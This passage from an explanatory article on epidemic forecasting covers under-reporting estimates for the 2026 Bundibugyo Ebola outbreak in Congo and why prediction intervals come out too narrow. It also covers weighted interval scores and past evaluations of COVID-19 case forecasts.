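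Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimated a reproduction number between 1.29 and 3.06 for the current outbreak (90% interval). That range includes both 2.51 and values near 1.4, so ECDC's criticism does not show that 2.51 was wrong. A separate set of scenarios with a reproduction number near 1.4 would have shown readers how much the projections depended on that number.

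### Ratios with different denominators

Several groups published estimates of how many times larger the outbreak was than the official count. The first two rows below and the 13 June row come from ECDC. The ratios for 20 May, 27 May and 20 August are calculated from the published numbers.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Estimated cases or infections | Official count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
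| 16 May | Imperial and WHO | about 400 to 800 | 336 suspected | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Mid-May | Epistorm, a US modelling group | – | Reported cases | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| 20 May | Imperial and WHO | 400 to 900 | 516 suspected | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| 27 May | Imperial and WHO | 280 to 2,520 | 1,031 suspected or confirmed | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| 13 June | Epiforecasts | 2,321 to 8,011 | 782 confirmed | 3.0 to 10.2 |
| 20 August | Africa CDC | 10,000 to 15,000 | 5,105 confirmed | 2.0 to 2.9 |

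The ratio appears to jump in June because the official count changed, though the jump could be mistaken for a sudden worsening of surveillance. By early June, Congo's situation reports no longer gave suspected cases, and the confirmed count was much lower, at 381 on 3 June. Dividing the estimate for 27 May by those 381 cases instead of the 1,031 raises its upper end from 2.4 to 6.6 times the official count, although the estimated outbreak is the same.

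The two counts also have different errors. The suspected count includes people with other diseases, while the confirmed count leaves out patients who died or recovered without a test. An analyst therefore cannot apply a correction factor from May to the confirmed cases of June, and should never join the two counts into one series.

The estimates are not independent either, because the model in epiforecasts' *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026) takes some of its starting assumptions from McCabe and colleagues. The model is fitted jointly to suspected and confirmed cases, suspected and confirmed deaths, and the cases and deaths exported to Uganda. This is a sensible way to use incomplete data, but most of the information came from the suspected cases and deaths, which stopped being published earlier than the confirmed ones, so the estimate for 13 June relied heavily on older data.

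The August estimate, by Congo's National Institute of Biomedical Research, Imperial College and other partners, put the outbreak at two to three times its official size. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, presented it on 20 August. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026) quotes an official who stressed that the figures were model estimates. The headline uses the upper end of the range, as does Cullinan (2026) in *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*.

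Africa CDC also said that health workers were detecting only 30 to 40% of cases. With 5,105 confirmed cases, that would mean about 12,800 to 17,000 in total, somewhat more than the agency's estimate. Both figures could be right if detection had been better earlier in the outbreak, but they may just be rough.

### The outcome on 22 August

The CDC's scenarios ended on 22 August. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases, gives 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths in Congo for data up to that day. The confirmed and estimated totals fall in different outcome categories:

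| Number taken as the truth | CDC category | Chance with 20% isolated | Chance with 70% isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,514 confirmed cases | Under 10,000 | 15% | 94% |
| 10,000 to 15,000 estimated cases | 10,000 to 19,999 | 20% | 5% |

These chances are for 50 deaths on 24 May. The outbreak stayed in the lowest category according to the confirmed count, but the estimated total would put it in the middle one. The simulations counted every case, reported or not, so the estimated total is the right figure to compare with them, although it is much less certain.

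The confirmed count is almost certainly too low. According to Xinhua, Africa CDC reported in August that fewer than 10% of detected patients were known contacts and fewer than 40% had a link to a confirmed case. Bundibugyo virus can also cause milder and less typical symptoms than the Zaire species, which makes patients harder to recognise. The outbreak belongs in the middle category if ρ was below about 55%.

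Even without correction, the 2,642 confirmed deaths fall in the CDC's middle category of 2,000 to 3,999, which had only a 7% chance with 70% isolation. Deaths alone do not determine the number of cases, because the estimate also depends on the fatality ratio. Confirmed cases doubled about every 27 days between 1 July and 22 August. With that growth rate and all deaths recorded, the formula from May gives about 8,800 cases at a fatality ratio of 40% and 13,500 at 26%, a range that includes the 10,000 boundary. At 61%, the upper end of Epiforecasts' estimate, it gives only about 5,700 cases, barely more than the confirmed count. Any unrecorded deaths would raise all of these figures.

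The choice of total also affects which scenario to compare with the outcome. If the confirmed count was complete, health workers had found every patient and could have isolated most of them. If they found only 30 to 40%, they cannot have isolated more than that, so the closest scenarios are those with 20% and 50% isolation, which gave a 65% and a 17% chance, respectively, of at least 20,000 cases. A total of 10,000 to 15,000 is compatible with either scenario, and one outbreak is not enough to tell whether the CDC's probabilities were too high. Nor is the total enough to tell whether ECDC's criticism was right, because a lower reproduction number and more cautious behaviour would each have reduced it.

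The confirmed count has since passed 10,000 too, with WHO reporting 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths as of 2 December 2026. The outbreak had reached 69 health zones across eight provinces, and 44 of those zones still had active transmission. Laboratories confirmed an average of 77 cases a day between 1 July and 26 August, when WHO had counted 5,794 cases, and have confirmed an average of 69 a day since. The similar rates could reflect steady transmission or a limit on how many patients the health services can find and test. If the ratios from August still held, there would have been about 25,000 to 37,000 cases by early December.

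## Why prediction intervals still come out too narrow

An analyst can put wide error bars on every past count and still publish a prediction interval that is much too narrow. The error bars affect the interval only through the model. If the model counts the same information twice, leaves out chance or assumes the wrong shape for the epidemic, wider bars won't make up for it. These mistakes leave visible traces:

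| Cause | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Fitting cumulative totals | The curve runs very close to the totals but stays on one side of them for weeks |
| No chance in transmission | The interval hardly widens further into the future |
| Errors shared by many weeks | The interval keeps shrinking as the analyst adds weeks, and one correction changes many past counts |
| Wrong curve | Intervals from different curves don't overlap, and recent projections all miss on the same side |

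### Cumulative counts

Outbreak reports usually begin with the total so far. According to *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level*, most transmission models of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, especially the early ones, used national totals. Each total includes all the earlier counts, so if the count for week 3 is 20 cases too high, every total from then on is also 20 too high.

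Suppose an outbreak produces 100 reported cases a week, and each weekly count has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. After n weeks, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 10√n, which is 30 after nine weeks and 32 after ten. Those two errors have a correlation of 0.95, because the totals share nine weeks of data. The totals also look more precise than they are, because an error of 30 in 900 cases is about 3%, compared with 10% for a weekly count.

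If the analyst estimates the number of cases per week by fitting a straight line to the ten cumulative totals, the line passes close to all of them, so the usual formula gives a standard error of only about 1.0 case a week. The true standard error is 3.5, so a 95% interval would contain the right answer only about half the time. Averaging the ten weekly counts has a standard error of 3.2, which the usual formula calculates correctly. Fitting the totals is therefore slightly less precise than averaging the weekly counts, but its reported standard error is about a third as large.

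King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured this effect in a model of Ebola. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise. Each outbreak started with 10 infected people in a population the size of Guinea's, with a basic reproduction number, R₀, of 1.4 and a reporting rate of 20%. The lowest noise level was Poisson scatter alone, and the other two added scatter of about 45% and 71% of the expected count. They then fitted a deterministic model, in which the same parameters always produce the same epidemic, to the weekly counts and to the totals.

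Fits to weekly counts and to cumulative totals both gave roughly the right R₀ on average, because the two grow at the same rate early on. The fits to weekly counts also recovered the true amount of scatter. The fits to totals greatly underestimated it, and their 99% intervals for R₀ were much narrower, containing the true value only about 25% of the time. If the estimates were normally distributed, those intervals would have had to be about eight times as wide to reach 99% coverage. A second set of fits, by ordinary least squares, also produced intervals that were much too narrow.

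King and colleagues then used weekly reports from West Africa up to 1 October 2014. The table compares a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts with a deterministic model fitted to totals. The stochastic model includes chance in transmission. Extra scatter is the amount beyond Poisson scatter, given as a share of the expected count.

| Country | 95% interval for R₀, weekly counts | 95% interval for R₀, totals | Extra scatter, weekly counts | Extra scatter, totals |
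|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.24 | 61% | 15% |
| Liberia | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 49% | 14% |
| Sierra Leone | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.25 to 1.31 | 19% | 3% |

King and colleagues fixed the reporting probability ρ at 20% in these fits because the data could not determine it, so none of the intervals allow for a change in reporting.

Other researchers' intervals show the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, compares 16 estimates of R₀ for single countries. The median interval was about 85% narrower for the 11 models that used cumulative case counts than for the five that used weekly or similar counts. The 11 models came from only five publications and also differed from the others in ways besides their data, so cumulative counts may not explain the whole gap.

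### Chance in transmission

*Noise Is Not Error* points out that a deterministic model treats every gap between its curve and the data as error. Some of that gap comes from chance in who infects whom, which also affects later weeks. Suppose 100 people are infectious and infect an average of 1.5 others each, with a standard deviation of 3.6 because most infect nobody and a few infect many. The expected number of cases in the next generation is 150, with a standard deviation of 36, or 24%. After four generations, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected number because each generation adds more random variation. A deterministic model includes none of this uncertainty, however far ahead it runs.

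In King and colleagues' projections for Sierra Leone, the deterministic model fitted to totals had a narrow band that widened too slowly. The stochastic model fitted to weekly counts had a much wider band that grew as the projections went further into the future.

Most of the difference in the R₀ intervals came from the choice of data. For Liberia, the deterministic and stochastic models both gave an interval of 1.7 to 2.2 with weekly counts and 1.9 to 2.1 with totals. The simulations fitted only deterministic models, so they don't show what coverage a stochastic model would have achieved. The evidence against using totals is therefore stronger than the evidence against using deterministic models.

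King and colleagues nevertheless advise against both. They recommend fitting raw counts, never cumulative totals, checking what happens when the data violate an assumption, avoiding deterministic forecasts, and preferring stochastic models in most circumstances. The advice against deterministic forecasts is sound for longer projections but seems too strict for those of a few weeks, where an analyst can add a margin for chance.

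Analysts can also test a stochastic model by simulating many series from the fitted model and checking whether the real one would look typical among them. In Guinea and Liberia, successive weekly counts were more alike than in nearly all of the 500 simulations. King and colleagues suggest that the epidemic was made up of local outbreaks, whereas the model assumed that everyone in a country mixed evenly. King, Ionides and He (2026), in *Case Study*, repeat the test for Guinea with the logarithms of the counts. The correlation between successive weeks was 0.76 in the data and 0.61 in the average simulation, and about 8% of simulations had a higher correlation than the data. That is much weaker evidence against the model, so the result depends partly on how the analyst measures smoothness.

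The same test shows the problem with cumulative totals. If a model puts an independent error on each total, some of its simulated totals will fall from one week to the next, whereas real totals fall only when someone revises them.

### Errors shared by many weeks

Weekly counts can share errors too, for instance when the same laboratory shortage affects all of them. Write the error in the logarithm of week t's count as u + eₜ. The shared part, u, is the same every week and has standard deviation a. The independent part, eₜ, has standard deviation b. The average error over n weeks is

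(1/n) Σ (u + eₜ) = u + (1/n) Σ eₜ.

The sum of the n independent errors has variance nb². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves b²/n. The shared error appears n times in the sum, so dividing by n gives u again. Therefore

variance of the average = a² + b²/n.

Averaging shrinks the independent error by the square root of n and leaves the shared error untouched. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.30, an analyst who treats the whole error as independent gets these results:

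| Weeks averaged | Independent part, b/√n | True standard error | Analyst's standard error | True coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 71% |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 50% |

More data makes this analyst's interval less reliable, because the interval keeps narrowing while the true standard error never falls below 0.20. At that standard error, the estimated average level could still be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Any number of weeks gives no more information about the level than (a² + b²)/a² = 3.25 weeks with independent errors would.

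An error that lasts for only part of the series also affects the growth rate. Suppose testing rules change halfway through ten weeks. The first five weeks share one error and the last five share another, unrelated to the first, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. The fitted growth rate then has a standard error of 0.043 a week. Treating the errors as independent from week to week gives 0.022, so the 95% interval contains the true growth rate only 69% of the time.

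Congo's Ebola count contained a shared error in July 2026. Officials reconciled the records of Ituri and North Kivu with the national ones and added more than 300 confirmed cases (To Vima, *Congo Ebola Cases Surpass 3,000 After Data Review*, 2026), about a tenth of the new total of 2,905. Some of the added cases were from earlier in the outbreak (WHO, 2026), so earlier totals had been too low together, and their scatter would not have revealed the error.

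### A curve that has to flatten

Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, fitted four curves to 21 cumulative totals of confirmed cases in the same outbreak. The totals came from Congo's daily reports between 14 May and 14 July, when the count stood at 2,073. The exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate. The logistic curve speeds up, then slows symmetrically until it flattens. The Gompertz curve starts to slow earlier and takes longer to flatten, and the Richards curve adds a shape parameter to the logistic.

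The Gompertz curve fitted best, with a typical error of 34 cases, compared with 56 for the logistic and 128 for the exponential. Its formula is

C(t) = K exp(−b e^(−gt)),

where C(t) is the total on day t, K is the final total, and b and g are constants. The growth rate of the total is g × ln(K/C), which falls to zero as C approaches K. Anyone who fits this curve has already assumed that the outbreak will end. The data only affect the estimate of when, and at what total.

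Slower growth in a total is poor evidence that an outbreak is ending. If new cases stay at 48 a day, the total grows by 2.3% a day at 2,073 cases and by only 0.4% at 10,839. Subtracting the totals that Mwenebitu and colleagues list from one another shows what happened to new cases:

| Period in 2026 | New confirmed cases per day | Growth rate of the total per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May to 3 June | 28 | 0.129 |
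| 3 to 13 June | 40 | 0.072 |
| 13 to 23 June | 34 | 0.036 |
| 23 June to 3 July | 41 | 0.031 |
| 3 to 14 July | 50 | 0.028 |

Some of these cases may be revisions, but the table shows no sign of a decline. In the fitted Gompertz curve, new cases peak at about 44 a day around 26 June and fall to 38 by 14 July. An analyst could have seen this mismatch in the weekly counts before making any projection.

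Mwenebitu and colleagues extended the logistic and Gompertz curves for six months as two scenarios. A third scenario added 47.6 cases a day, the average of the previous two weeks. The last column gives WHO's counts for Congo close to each date:

| Date | Logistic | Gompertz | Constant increase | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | 2,388 | 2,898 | 3,550 | 4,665 (12 August) |
| 14 October 2026 | 2,434 | 3,428 | 6,456 | 8,728 (6 October) |
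| 14 January 2027 | 2,435 | 3,508 | 10,839 | 12,550 (2 December) |

The reported total was above every scenario each time. By 17 November, two months before the end of the scenario, WHO had counted 11,613 cases, which was already more than the highest six-month figure. The July reconciliation explains little of this, since the total for 12 August would still have been around 4,300 without those 300 or so cases.

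For January, the logistic scenario had a 95% range of 2,182 to 2,722 and the Gompertz scenario one of 3,049 to 4,110. Mwenebitu and colleagues calculated these ranges by resampling residuals, the gaps between the fitted curve and the data. They redistributed the residuals at random along the curve, refitted the curve to the resulting artificial series, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each range covers the middle 95% of the resulting projections.

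This method measures how much K and the other constants would change if the residuals had been different. It assumes that the curve is right and that a residual from May could just as well have occurred in July. The second assumption is false for cumulative totals. The two ranges come from the same 21 numbers but don't overlap, so the choice of curve matters more than any source of error the ranges include. The researchers also tried a Bayesian fit with overdispersed counts, which did not change their conclusions. That fit also used the Gompertz curve, so it could not have shown that the curve was wrong.

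A different fit gave a better warning of the uncertainty. The researchers had limited the Richards curve's shape parameter to positive values, and the best fit lay at the limit, where the curve is almost identical to the Gompertz. Without the limit, the typical error fell to 19 cases and the projected final total rose above 24,000. Two curves that both followed the data closely thus gave projected totals that differed sevenfold. Mwenebitu and colleagues conclude that data up to 14 July could not determine the outbreak's final size.

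They also checked the Gompertz curve by fitting it to shorter series and projecting the total for 14 July. All four projections were too low:

| Data up to | Days ahead | Projected total (actual: 2,073) | Error | Share of new cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 22 | 1,514 | −27.0% | about 56% |
| 27 June | 17 | 1,620 | −21.9% | 57% |
| 3 July | 11 | 1,820 | −12.2% | 46% |
| 8 July | 6 | 1,956 | −5.6% | 42% |

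The last column compares the projected increase with the actual one, and its first entry uses an interpolated starting count. The 5.6% error makes the projection look more accurate than it was, because the authorities had already counted most of the total when the projection began. The projection missed 117 of the 281 cases added in the following six days. Mwenebitu and colleagues note that the error narrowed as later observations came in, but the later projections also covered fewer days, and the error was about 1% per day ahead in all four.

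The researchers point out that the checks share a target date and much of their data, so four misses in the same direction do not establish a general pattern. They call the scenarios conditional and highly uncertain, and warn against reading them as upper bounds or as estimates of the final size. They had chosen 14 July as the data cutoff in advance, and they say that much higher totals in August would strengthen the evidence of underprediction. These warnings are clear and fair, but the paper came out on 6 October, when the reported total was already more than twice the top of the Gompertz range. A comparison with that total would have been more informative than the 95% ranges.

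### Remedies and their costs

Fitting new cases per week removes much of the false precision, but it takes more work because subtracting one total from the next turns every revision into a false spike or dip. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), a briefing from a group that compiles case records, lists several such problems in Congo's reports. The July reconciliation lowered the counts of some health zones while raising the national total, and the reports for 28 and 29 July never came out. In another July report, the health-zone counts for Ituri added up to 66 fewer cases than the provincial total. If an analyst used the lower figure for one day, new cases would be 66 too low that day and 66 too high the next. The error affects only those two days, and the analyst can give them wide error bars or merge them.

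Treating the reporting error as shared within a period takes more computing. Fadikar and colleagues estimate one reporting rate for each time window, together with the transmission rate, and use the results as starting assumptions for the next window. They save the state of each simulated epidemic to avoid restarting from the first day, but still rely on high-performance computers. A small outbreak team can get much of the benefit from a simple simulation that draws one random reporting rate, ρ, per period. Both approaches need outside evidence for the size of the shared error.

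Combining several models helps only if they make different assumptions. For 12 August, the curves in the Congo study give about 2,380 cases (logistic), 2,860 (Gompertz) and 7,070 (exponential). The reported 4,665 lies inside that range, but a planner would have had to prepare for a threefold difference in cases. Weighting the models by how well they fitted would have removed this protection, because the usual formula, applied to the study's fit scores, gives the Gompertz curve 87% of the weight, the nearly identical Richards curve 13%, and the others almost none. Fitting the curves to cumulative totals makes this worse, because it overstates the evidence for one curve over another.

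An analyst can also widen the interval to match past forecast errors. In the two longest checks of the Gompertz curve, the logarithm of the projected total was too low by about 0.014 for each day ahead. If errors kept growing at that rate, the projected total would be too low by a factor of 1.5 after 29 days. Allowing for that error raises the upper end of the projection for 12 August to about 4,300, close to the 4,665 reported, which included about 300 reconciled cases. For January 2027, the same rule would put the upper end at nearly 50,000. An interval that wide is of little use for planning, but a narrow one isn't justified for a six-month projection when the checks reached no more than 22 days ahead.

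## Checking the intervals against what happened

An analyst needs a fair record of past errors to widen an interval by the right amount. Published counts change after the forecast, there may be several counts to choose from, and a poor model can look good if it isn't compared with a simple one. The analyst should therefore decide on most of the procedure before the outcome is known.

### Fixing the data and the target

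The analyst should save the case data as they stand on the day of the forecast, because authorities later revise their counts. Lopez and colleagues found that 17% of the weekly state counts they checked in the United States later changed, with revisions in 43 of 51 jurisdictions. A model tested on the revised counts uses information that no forecaster had at the time, including late reports that an analyst would have had to estimate.

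The analyst also has to specify which count to treat as the truth, including its publisher, its case definition and the date on which to read it. This choice can decide the result, as it did for the 2026 Ebola scenarios, where the confirmed count and the estimated total fell in different outcome categories. Bracher and colleagues preregistered their study of forecasts for Germany and Poland. They scored the forecasts against ECDC data and again against Johns Hopkins University data, and the overall results held.

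Some published counts are plainly wrong, such as Missouri's negative count for one week in April 2021. Lopez and colleagues left such weeks out. An analyst should write down the rule for excluding weeks before checking the forecasts, because afterwards it is tempting to look for faults in the weeks that the model missed.

### Coverage by horizon and phase

The analyst should compute coverage only from outcomes after the forecast date. Software such as *GrowthPredict*, a toolbox for fitting growth curves, can also compute coverage for the period used to fit the model, but good coverage in that period is weak evidence that the intervals will cover future outcomes.

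Overall coverage can hide serious failures in some weeks. If coverage is 98% in the 70% of weeks that are quiet and 50% in the 30% with rapid change, overall coverage is about 84%. The analyst should therefore calculate coverage separately for each horizon (the number of weeks ahead) and each phase of the epidemic. Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to classify weeks retrospectively as rising, peak, falling or low.

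Splitting past forecasts into groups leaves few in each, which weakens the evidence of calibration. Adding more places helps less than you might expect, because a new variant can make the forecasts for fifty states wrong in the same week.

The forecasts also need a simple baseline for comparison. The usual one takes last week's count as its central forecast for every coming week and sets the width of its intervals from how much counts have changed in the past. It doesn't model transmission, so a model that does worse has added nothing useful.

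### The weighted interval score

A wide interval improves coverage, but makes the forecast less useful. The weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe, puts width and misses into one number. The forecaster gives a median m and several intervals. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

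(α/2) × (u − l) + the distance by which y lies outside the interval.

With K intervals, the score is

WIS = [½ |y − m| + the sum of the K penalties] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better. Width is weighted by α/2, which is 0.025 for a 95% interval, so 40 extra cases of width add as much to the score as missing the observed count by one case. For a 50% interval, four extra cases add that much. With these weights, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the intervals they believe.

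Suppose three forecasters each give 50%, 80% and 95% intervals for next week's reported cases:

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,000 | 950 to 1,050 | 900 to 1,100 | 850 to 1,150 |
| Wide | 1,000 | 800 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,400 | 400 to 1,600 |
| Narrow, higher centre | 1,400 | 1,350 to 1,450 | 1,300 to 1,500 | 1,250 to 1,550 |

If the authorities report 1,500 cases, the wide forecast's median is 500 too low, which adds 250. The widths add 0.25 × 400 + 0.1 × 800 + 0.025 × 1,200 = 210. The outcome is 300 above the 50% interval, 100 above the 80% interval and inside the 95% interval, which adds 400. The total is 860, and dividing by 3.5 gives a score of 246. The other scores follow in the same way:

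| Forecast | Score if 1,020 cases | Score if 1,500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 18 | 429 |
| Wide | 63 | 246 |
| Narrow, higher centre | 309 | 44 |

If the count is 1,500, widening the first forecast cuts its score (lower is better) by 43%, while moving its centre to 1,400 cuts it by 90%. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the wide forecast would have a better average score than the narrow one once the higher count occurred in more than about a fifth of weeks.

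The score is measured in cases, so a few weeks at the top of a wave can dominate the average. Evaluators therefore usually divide a model's score by the baseline's score for the same places and weeks. A ratio below 1 means that the model did better. Using tested software is safer than programming the score from scratch. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the original paper's worked example had two values that were wrong by just over 1%.

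The score also doesn't account for how people will use the forecast. An error of 30 patients matters to a hospital with 20 free beds but hardly matters to one with 200. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose a version of the score with a threshold that the evaluator sets to suit the forecast's use.

### Too narrow or off-centre?

Low coverage shows that something is wrong with the intervals, but not what. To find out, divide each error by the standard deviation that the forecast implied. On the logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from l to u,

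z = (ln y − ln m) / s, where s = (ln u − ln l) / 3.92.

If the forecasts are calibrated and roughly normal on this scale, the z values average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. Here are two invented forecasters with eight forecasts each:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| z values | −2.4, 1.9, −1.1, 2.6, 0.4, −2.2, 2.3, −1.5 | 0.5, 3.2, 2.1, 0.9, 3.4, 1.7, 2.6, 1.6 |
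| Average | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Both forecasters' intervals have 50% coverage. Forecaster A is right on average but claims too much precision, and should make the intervals about twice as wide. Forecaster B's intervals are the right width but too low. Every outcome was above B's median, so B should look for a bias in the trend, which could come from mistaking a change in ρ for a change in transmission. Raising B's forecasts by two standard deviations would put all eight outcomes inside the intervals without widening them.

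In the earlier worked example, where ρ tripled in the first four weeks, the projection with equal error bars has a z of −5.1 and the one with wide early bars has −0.9. A single z of −5.1 is strong evidence of a fault, but identifying the kind of fault takes several forecasts, which should come from different waves. Eight forecasts made during the same surge may all be too low for the same reason, so they provide little more evidence than one.

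The average z value can also mislead. A model that reacts slowly will forecast too few cases while they rise and too many while they fall. Over a whole wave these errors cancel, and the z values look like Forecaster A's. Averaging each phase separately reveals the bias, but the bias is still hard to correct. Nobody knows for certain during a wave when it will turn, so part of the remedy has to be wider intervals.

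### US case forecasts, 2020–2021

Lopez and colleagues carried out the largest check of this kind on case forecasts. From July 2020 to December 2021, research teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which universities, companies and the CDC ran together. Their evaluation covers 26 models from 24 teams and about 9.7 million forecasts, one to four weeks ahead, for the country, its states and its counties. One of the models was the Hub's own ensemble, which took the median of all submitted forecasts.

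Most of the intervals were far too narrow. Only one model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level, and the lowest coverage was 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level.

Coverage was worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead, and it fell most when cases were changing fast. It was highest in the low phase between waves. Even the ensemble, one of the most reliable models, failed repeatedly when trends changed:

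| Forecasts from the ensemble | Result for the 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| States and territories, November 2020, as the winter wave began | Coverage below 50% even one week ahead |
| Whole country, January 2021, before a steep fall | Contained the reported count only one week ahead |
| Whole country, December 2021, as Omicron spread | Contained the reported count only one week ahead |
| All locations, last set that the CDC posted, December 2021 | Missed in most locations at every horizon |

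After this last set, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts.

Seven of 22 models beat the baseline for the states, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, a separate comparison, also found that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change. When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most models even though its flat central forecast was necessarily wrong. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's wider intervals.

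Most of the teams' forecasts were too low while cases rose and too high while they fell, and forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. If the errors had been normal and centred on zero, intervals with 50% coverage would have needed to be about three times as wide. But the errors were not centred on zero within a phase, so some of the extra width would only have made up for forecasts lagging behind the trend.

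LNQ-ens1, which combined three machine-learning models with weights that its team adjusted by hand each week, had the best coverage, close to 95% in every phase. That result calls for some caution because the team submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The ensemble's forecasts covered both waves and still beat the baseline on average in all four phases.

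### How much of the failure was due to reporting?

Lopez and colleagues tested whether bad data explained the results. They repeated the analysis without the weeks whose counts had later changed, and the scores were essentially the same. They then removed weeks with an abnormal daily count (about 3% of the total) and the week after each one, and the results were again similar. Backlogs and corrections therefore do not explain much of the failure.

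These checks are not conclusive. They used the weighted interval score rather than coverage. They also look for sudden irregularities, so they could miss a reporting rate that drifts for two months, which produces a smooth series with no outliers. Case definitions, laboratory capacity and the use of home tests all changed during the period, and Lopez and colleagues say these changes may have affected the forecasts.

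Drift in ρ is unlikely to be the main cause. On average, ρ rose too slowly during 2020 to matter much in a four-week forecast, although it could have changed faster in some weeks. In the Omicron wave, the spread of home tests would have lowered ρ and slowed the growth of reported cases. The December 2021 forecasts were still too low, so infections must have grown even faster than the forecasts implied.

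Most of the failure at turning points therefore probably came from changes in transmission and behaviour, which few of the models tried to predict. This conclusion applies to a period when testing was well established, and reporting mattered much more in the first weeks of the pandemic.

### The expert survey of March 2020

From February to May 2020, Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling every week and averaged their answers into a single probability distribution (McAndrew and Reich, *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). The fifth survey ran on 16 and 17 March (McAndrew and Reich, *COVID19 expert survey*) and became well known because its forecasts of US cases were much too low.

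Accounts of the survey disagree about the date the experts were forecasting. The news site FiveThirtyEight published forecasts for 29 March. Some readers thought this was a mistake, because the survey's own summary covers only the following week. McAndrew's slides, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*, show that the regular question was about "this coming Sunday", which would have been 22 March.

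The experts in fact forecast both dates. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, found the interval for 22 March in the survey's report and the one for 29 March in FiveThirtyEight's article. McAndrew and Reich's own database of outcomes has an entry for each question:

| Date | 80% interval | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
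| 22 March 2020 | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
| 29 March 2020 | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |

Power Line, a commentary site that summarised the article, reports that the central forecast for 29 March was about 20,000 cases. The reported count was seven times that and exceeded the highest value that 15 of the 18 experts had considered possible. Hot Air (2020), another commentary site, gives the error as a factor of six, which suggests that it or its source compared the forecast with a lower count.

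Testing expanded greatly in those two weeks. Hot Air reports 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day when the experts answered, and the economics blog Calculated Risk (2020) reports 95,484 on 29 March, 22% of them positive. The survey summary's figures imply about 3,500 reported cases on 15 March. By a rough calculation, if laboratories had stayed at 15,000 tests a day, with 22% positive, they would have added about 46,000 cases by 29 March, and the total of about 50,000 would have been inside the experts' interval. With so few tests, doctors would have tested sicker people and found a higher share positive, but that share would have had to average 37% to push the total above 81,500.

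Expanding testing therefore explains much of the miss, but the miss still counts as a forecasting error. The question was about reported cases, so the experts had to predict future testing too. US testing capacity had already grown rapidly in the weeks before the survey, so further growth was likely.

The experts knew that most infections were going unreported. *expert opinions*, a forum post that reproduces the survey's summary, gives their central estimate of ρ as 12%, with an 80% interval of 4 to 34%. The interval is wide, but it covers only the level of ρ on 15 March, not how ρ would change over the next two weeks. It may have been too narrow even for the level, since the simulations described earlier put ρ at about 1.7% on 14 March.

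Both outcomes were about 2.4 standard deviations above the central forecast on the logarithmic scale. Because the two forecasts share a cause, this is roughly one observation and cannot show whether the centre or the width was wrong. The other surveys suggest it was the centre, since in the first four the median forecast for the end of the week was 51% too low on average.

McAndrew and Reich nevertheless report that their 90% intervals contained the outcome in all 13 end-of-week forecasts. This is consistent with the miss for 22 March, which was of a narrower 80% interval. The 13 exclude the forecast for 29 March, which was made two weeks ahead. Perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time, and McAndrew and Reich think theirs were perhaps too broad.

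The experts' forecast of deaths shows how easily an interval can contain the outcome just by being wide. In the March survey, their 80% interval for US deaths in 2020 was 19,000 to 1.2 million. The reported total, 336,802, fell within it, but the upper limit was 63 times the lower one. A week after the survey, when much of the new testing capacity was in use, the experts forecast 117,000 cases for 29 March, 16% below the reported count.

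### Forecasting hospital admissions instead

Many forecasters have since turned from cases to hospital admissions. Very ill people go to hospital whether or not they can get a test, so admissions depend less on testing policy, and they are also closer to what planners need. Castro, Shelley and colleagues (2021), in *How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model*, note that before the pandemic US hospitals had only begun to consider forecasts for short-term staffing, and then suddenly needed them.

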